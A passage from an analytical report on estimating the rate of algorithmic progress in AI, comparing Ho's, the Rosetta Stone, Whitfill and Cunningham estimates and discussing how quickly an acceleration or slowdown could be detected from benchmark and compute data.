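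Ho's 10× is a judgment, not a measurement, and he acknowledges that it could easily change. It includes post-training, which the older estimates leave out. The only overall rate for post-training in his review is Anthropic's 3× a year, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate and does not explain. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training gives 9×, close to Ho's figure, although he does not say that he reached it this way.

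Ho also checks the guess against pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That suggests efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations explain part of the measured gains, but he isn't sure they account for the full amount.

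If the number of doublings per year fell by half, the rate would drop from 10× to 3.2× a year, still well inside his 80% interval.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't cover many years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

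score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. With α = 1, a model scores 50% when C equals D, 73% when C is one unit higher, and 95% when C is three units higher.

A model tested on both easy and hard benchmarks makes it possible to compare a model tested only on easy ones with a model tested only on hard ones. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero, because the scores determine only differences between values on the scale.

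On this scale, GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To find how much of this came from algorithms, the team assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They worked in three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Doubling compute therefore adds about 0.12 units.
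2. Subtract k × ln F from the capability of each frontier model. What remains, b, rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. The requirement falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models gave the lowest k and a rate of 20× a year, while the other two generations gave 4× and 5× a year. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

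They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all the models at once, rather than within families, gave 2.7× a year for models at the capability frontier, and the simple regression gave 20×. The estimate therefore ranges from 1.4 to 4.3 doublings a year depending on the method, a wider gap than the one between Ho and colleagues' 3× and Ho's later guess of 10×.

The method can't show whether the gains depend on scale, because it assumes that better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged. Testing this would require frontier-quality models of similar age trained with very different amounts of compute, such as 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and too few such models exist. The team estimated the yearly gain in capability at each of 19 compute levels, but the results, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, were too noisy to reveal a pattern.

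### How quickly a change would show up

The same team tested how soon their method would detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores in which capability growth doubles at a certain date. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit, and flagged an acceleration when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method flagged the doubling within two to three months.

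This is much faster than the tests described earlier suggest, but the method also gives many false alarms. In simulations of steady growth, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm is therefore at most 2.6 times as likely when growth has accelerated as when it hasn't, and should raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 10% to no more than about 23%. Strangely, the method detected an eightfold acceleration hardly any faster than a doubling. This may be partly because noise can trigger an alarm whatever the size of the real change.

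The fit to the real data had a breakpoint in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the team's threshold of 2.

The simulations did not include a slowdown, which would probably take longer to detect than a speedup. Halving a rate of 0.55 units a year changes it by 0.275, half as much as doubling it does. By the usual formula for the error of a slope, a change half as large takes about 1.6 times as long to detect with the same confidence, so the two to three months needed to detect a doubling would become three to five.

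Tracking only frontier models makes a slowdown take even longer to detect. Each record is a new data point, and records come quickly after an acceleration but become rarer after a slowdown. After a complete halt, there would be none except by chance. But a few months without a record is quite normal. In Epoch AI's data for its Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach, 104 days passed between the records set by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

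A slowdown in algorithms alone would be even harder to detect. At the team's central estimates, algorithms contribute about 0.30 of the 0.55 units of yearly capability growth, and compute contributes the rest. If algorithmic progress halved while compute kept growing at the same rate, capability growth would fall only to 0.40 units a year. Detecting that would take about 2.4 times as long as detecting a doubling, or five to seven months. Without good data on compute, the analyst still couldn't tell it apart from a fall in compute growth from about 4.5× to 1.9× a year.

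### From faster capability growth to faster algorithms

In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the precise growth rate remained uncertain.

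The fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks that are harder to check.

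Faster capability growth can come from several sources. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers began using more compute to answer questions, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write out longer reasoning. Only some of these changes reduce the training compute needed for a given capability.

To convert growth in capability into algorithmic progress, an analyst needs to know how fast training compute grew and how much capability each doubling of compute adds. The capability added per doubling has to be the same for all the models and years compared. The analyst also has to hold the compute used to answer questions constant and count all the compute used in training.

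The Capabilities Index shows how much these assumptions matter. Its scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. Converting the Rosetta Stone estimate of k to the index's scale gives about 2.8 points per doubling. The table shows the rate of algorithmic progress that would explain 14 points a year under each assumption.

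| Growth in training compute | If a doubling adds 4.5 points | If a doubling adds 2.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 2.2× a year | 8× a year |
| 2× a year | 4.3× a year | 16× a year |
| None | 8.6× a year | 32× a year |

The same capability trend is consistent with algorithmic progress of anywhere from 2.2× to 32× a year. The slower trend of 6 points a year also gives odd results. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, it implies that effective compute grew only 2.5× a year, so if training compute grew 4× a year, algorithms must have become worse.

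Better data on compute would narrow this range, but developers publish little. Cunningham and colleagues cite compute growth of 4× to 5× a year since 2010 and say that data since 2024 are scarce. Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would point to the lower rows of the table. Spending figures can't resolve the uncertainty because they cover much more than the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

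Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, creates a further problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability for about 3% of its training compute. An analyst who ignores the larger model's training would record a gain of more than 30×. But only developers who have a better model to copy can make this gain, so it doesn't show that they could reach new capabilities with less compute.

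The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues depends on the same kind of subtraction. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by about 1.19 a year. In two families of open models, the logarithm of the horizon rose by 0.454 for each increase of 1 in the logarithm of training compute, so the logarithm of effective compute must rise by about 2.6 a year to match the trend. Growth in training compute accounts for roughly 1.35 of that, which leaves 1.27 for algorithms, or 3.5× a year.

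Small changes in the inputs have large effects on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. METR researchers saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024. With the other inputs unchanged, that would raise the estimate from 3.5× to about 25× a year. Whitfill and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from two model families.

### Recent capability scores and their error bars

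The frontier of the Capabilities Index shows no sign of a slowdown through mid-2026. It rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If algorithmic progress had slowed sharply while compute growth held up, the frontier should have started to rise more slowly.

The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5 has no interval because its score defines the scale. Given this uncertainty alone, growth since GPT-5 could be 11 to 19 points a year, which would rule out a halving of the growth rate but not a fall of a quarter. Even steady growth at the frontier is weak evidence about algorithmic progress if compute growth changed at the same time.

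Scores are often least certain at the two ends of the record. The interval for the original GPT-4 is 9 points wide, compared with 3 points for OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 and 6 for Claude Fable 5. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains one cause with a simplified model of the index. In that model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, implies an index value of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The newest models are therefore hard to place until harder tests appear, and a recent slowdown would have to show up in their scores.

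When Epoch AI revised the index in November 2026, it changed how it calculates the uncertainty. The original Rosetta Stone error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, which does not correspond to any stated probability. The current version is a Bayesian model, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, and Epoch AI said in its announcement that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparison of models.

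A Bayesian analysis estimates many plausible sets of values instead of one best set. An analyst could fit two lines to each plausible history of the frontier and count how often the later line is flatter. The result would then reflect the uncertainty from errors that several models share, such as a misjudged benchmark difficulty. These errors matter because Epoch AI, according to its *FAQ*, infers difficulty from overlapping results, so new results can change the scores of old models.

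Better-justified intervals are not necessarily narrower. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction that extends the model to several kinds of ability, ran its fit ten times. Four runs converged on a second solution, which moved the predicted dates for AI to match certain groups of people by a few months to years. Reporting only the best fit would have hidden this disagreement. The revision also leaves the compute estimates as uncertain as before.

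### A forecast of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow in future. They assume that it depends on compute for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the accumulated gain from algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much research speeds up when compute increases. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

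They combined this with OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but in the forecast this happens in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More human researchers could soften the effect. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if the number of staff kept growing by 1.6× a year while compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They assume that AI systems can't speed up research enough to make up for the shortage of compute.

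We can't establish from the past record that compute growth drives algorithmic progress in this way. Compute and time horizons both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so many other relationships would fit equally well. The forecast is still useful for detecting a slowdown because it gives a date and a cause in advance, which justifies using the lower threshold for a known breakpoint.

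### What developers say

Developers know their own training compute, so their statements could be better evidence than outside estimates. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year, up from 1.68×. He published no measurements behind the 4×, so outsiders can't check it.

The 1.68× matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, so Amodei was comparing a measured rate for one kind of model with a guess about another. His statement is some evidence that a well-informed person thought progress was fast in 2025, but very weak evidence that it had accelerated.

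When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). If algorithms improved no faster as a result, the return to research effort would have fallen.

### Faster progress or a different measure

Most of the difference between estimates of 3× and 20× a year probably comes from the choice of measure. The Rosetta Stone paper reports rates from 2.7× to 20× for different methods applied to nearly the same data. Whitfill and colleagues included post-training and data up to 2025, and their central estimate was only 3.5×, although this is a six-year average and could hide a speed-up at the end. Estimates of pre-training alone show no sign of a speed-up. They are 3.0× and 2.1× for periods ending in 2023, and 1.6× for Patel and Han's small experiments up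 to 2025.

Some of the rise is probably real, though. Capability growth roughly doubled in 2024 on several measures, and nothing suggests that training compute started growing much faster. The likely causes are therefore better training methods and longer thinking, which Ho and Berg credited about equally in their analysis of reasoning models. The improvement seems to be concentrated in math and programming. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the improvement is a lasting change in the rate and how much is a single large step. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but he is unsure how fast it was before.

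These questions were still open in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues listed existing estimates of 3×, 3.5× and 10× a year, along with Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. None of these measures progress within 2026. The 700× fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 extends into 2026, but it compares only two points in time.

The choice among these figures can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues used 3× to calculate whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without growth in other inputs. At 3×, this would require each additional point on the Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. If they had changed only that figure, to Ho's 10×, the requirement would have been about 7%, and their 9% estimate would have implied that a self-sustaining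 acceleration had already begun.
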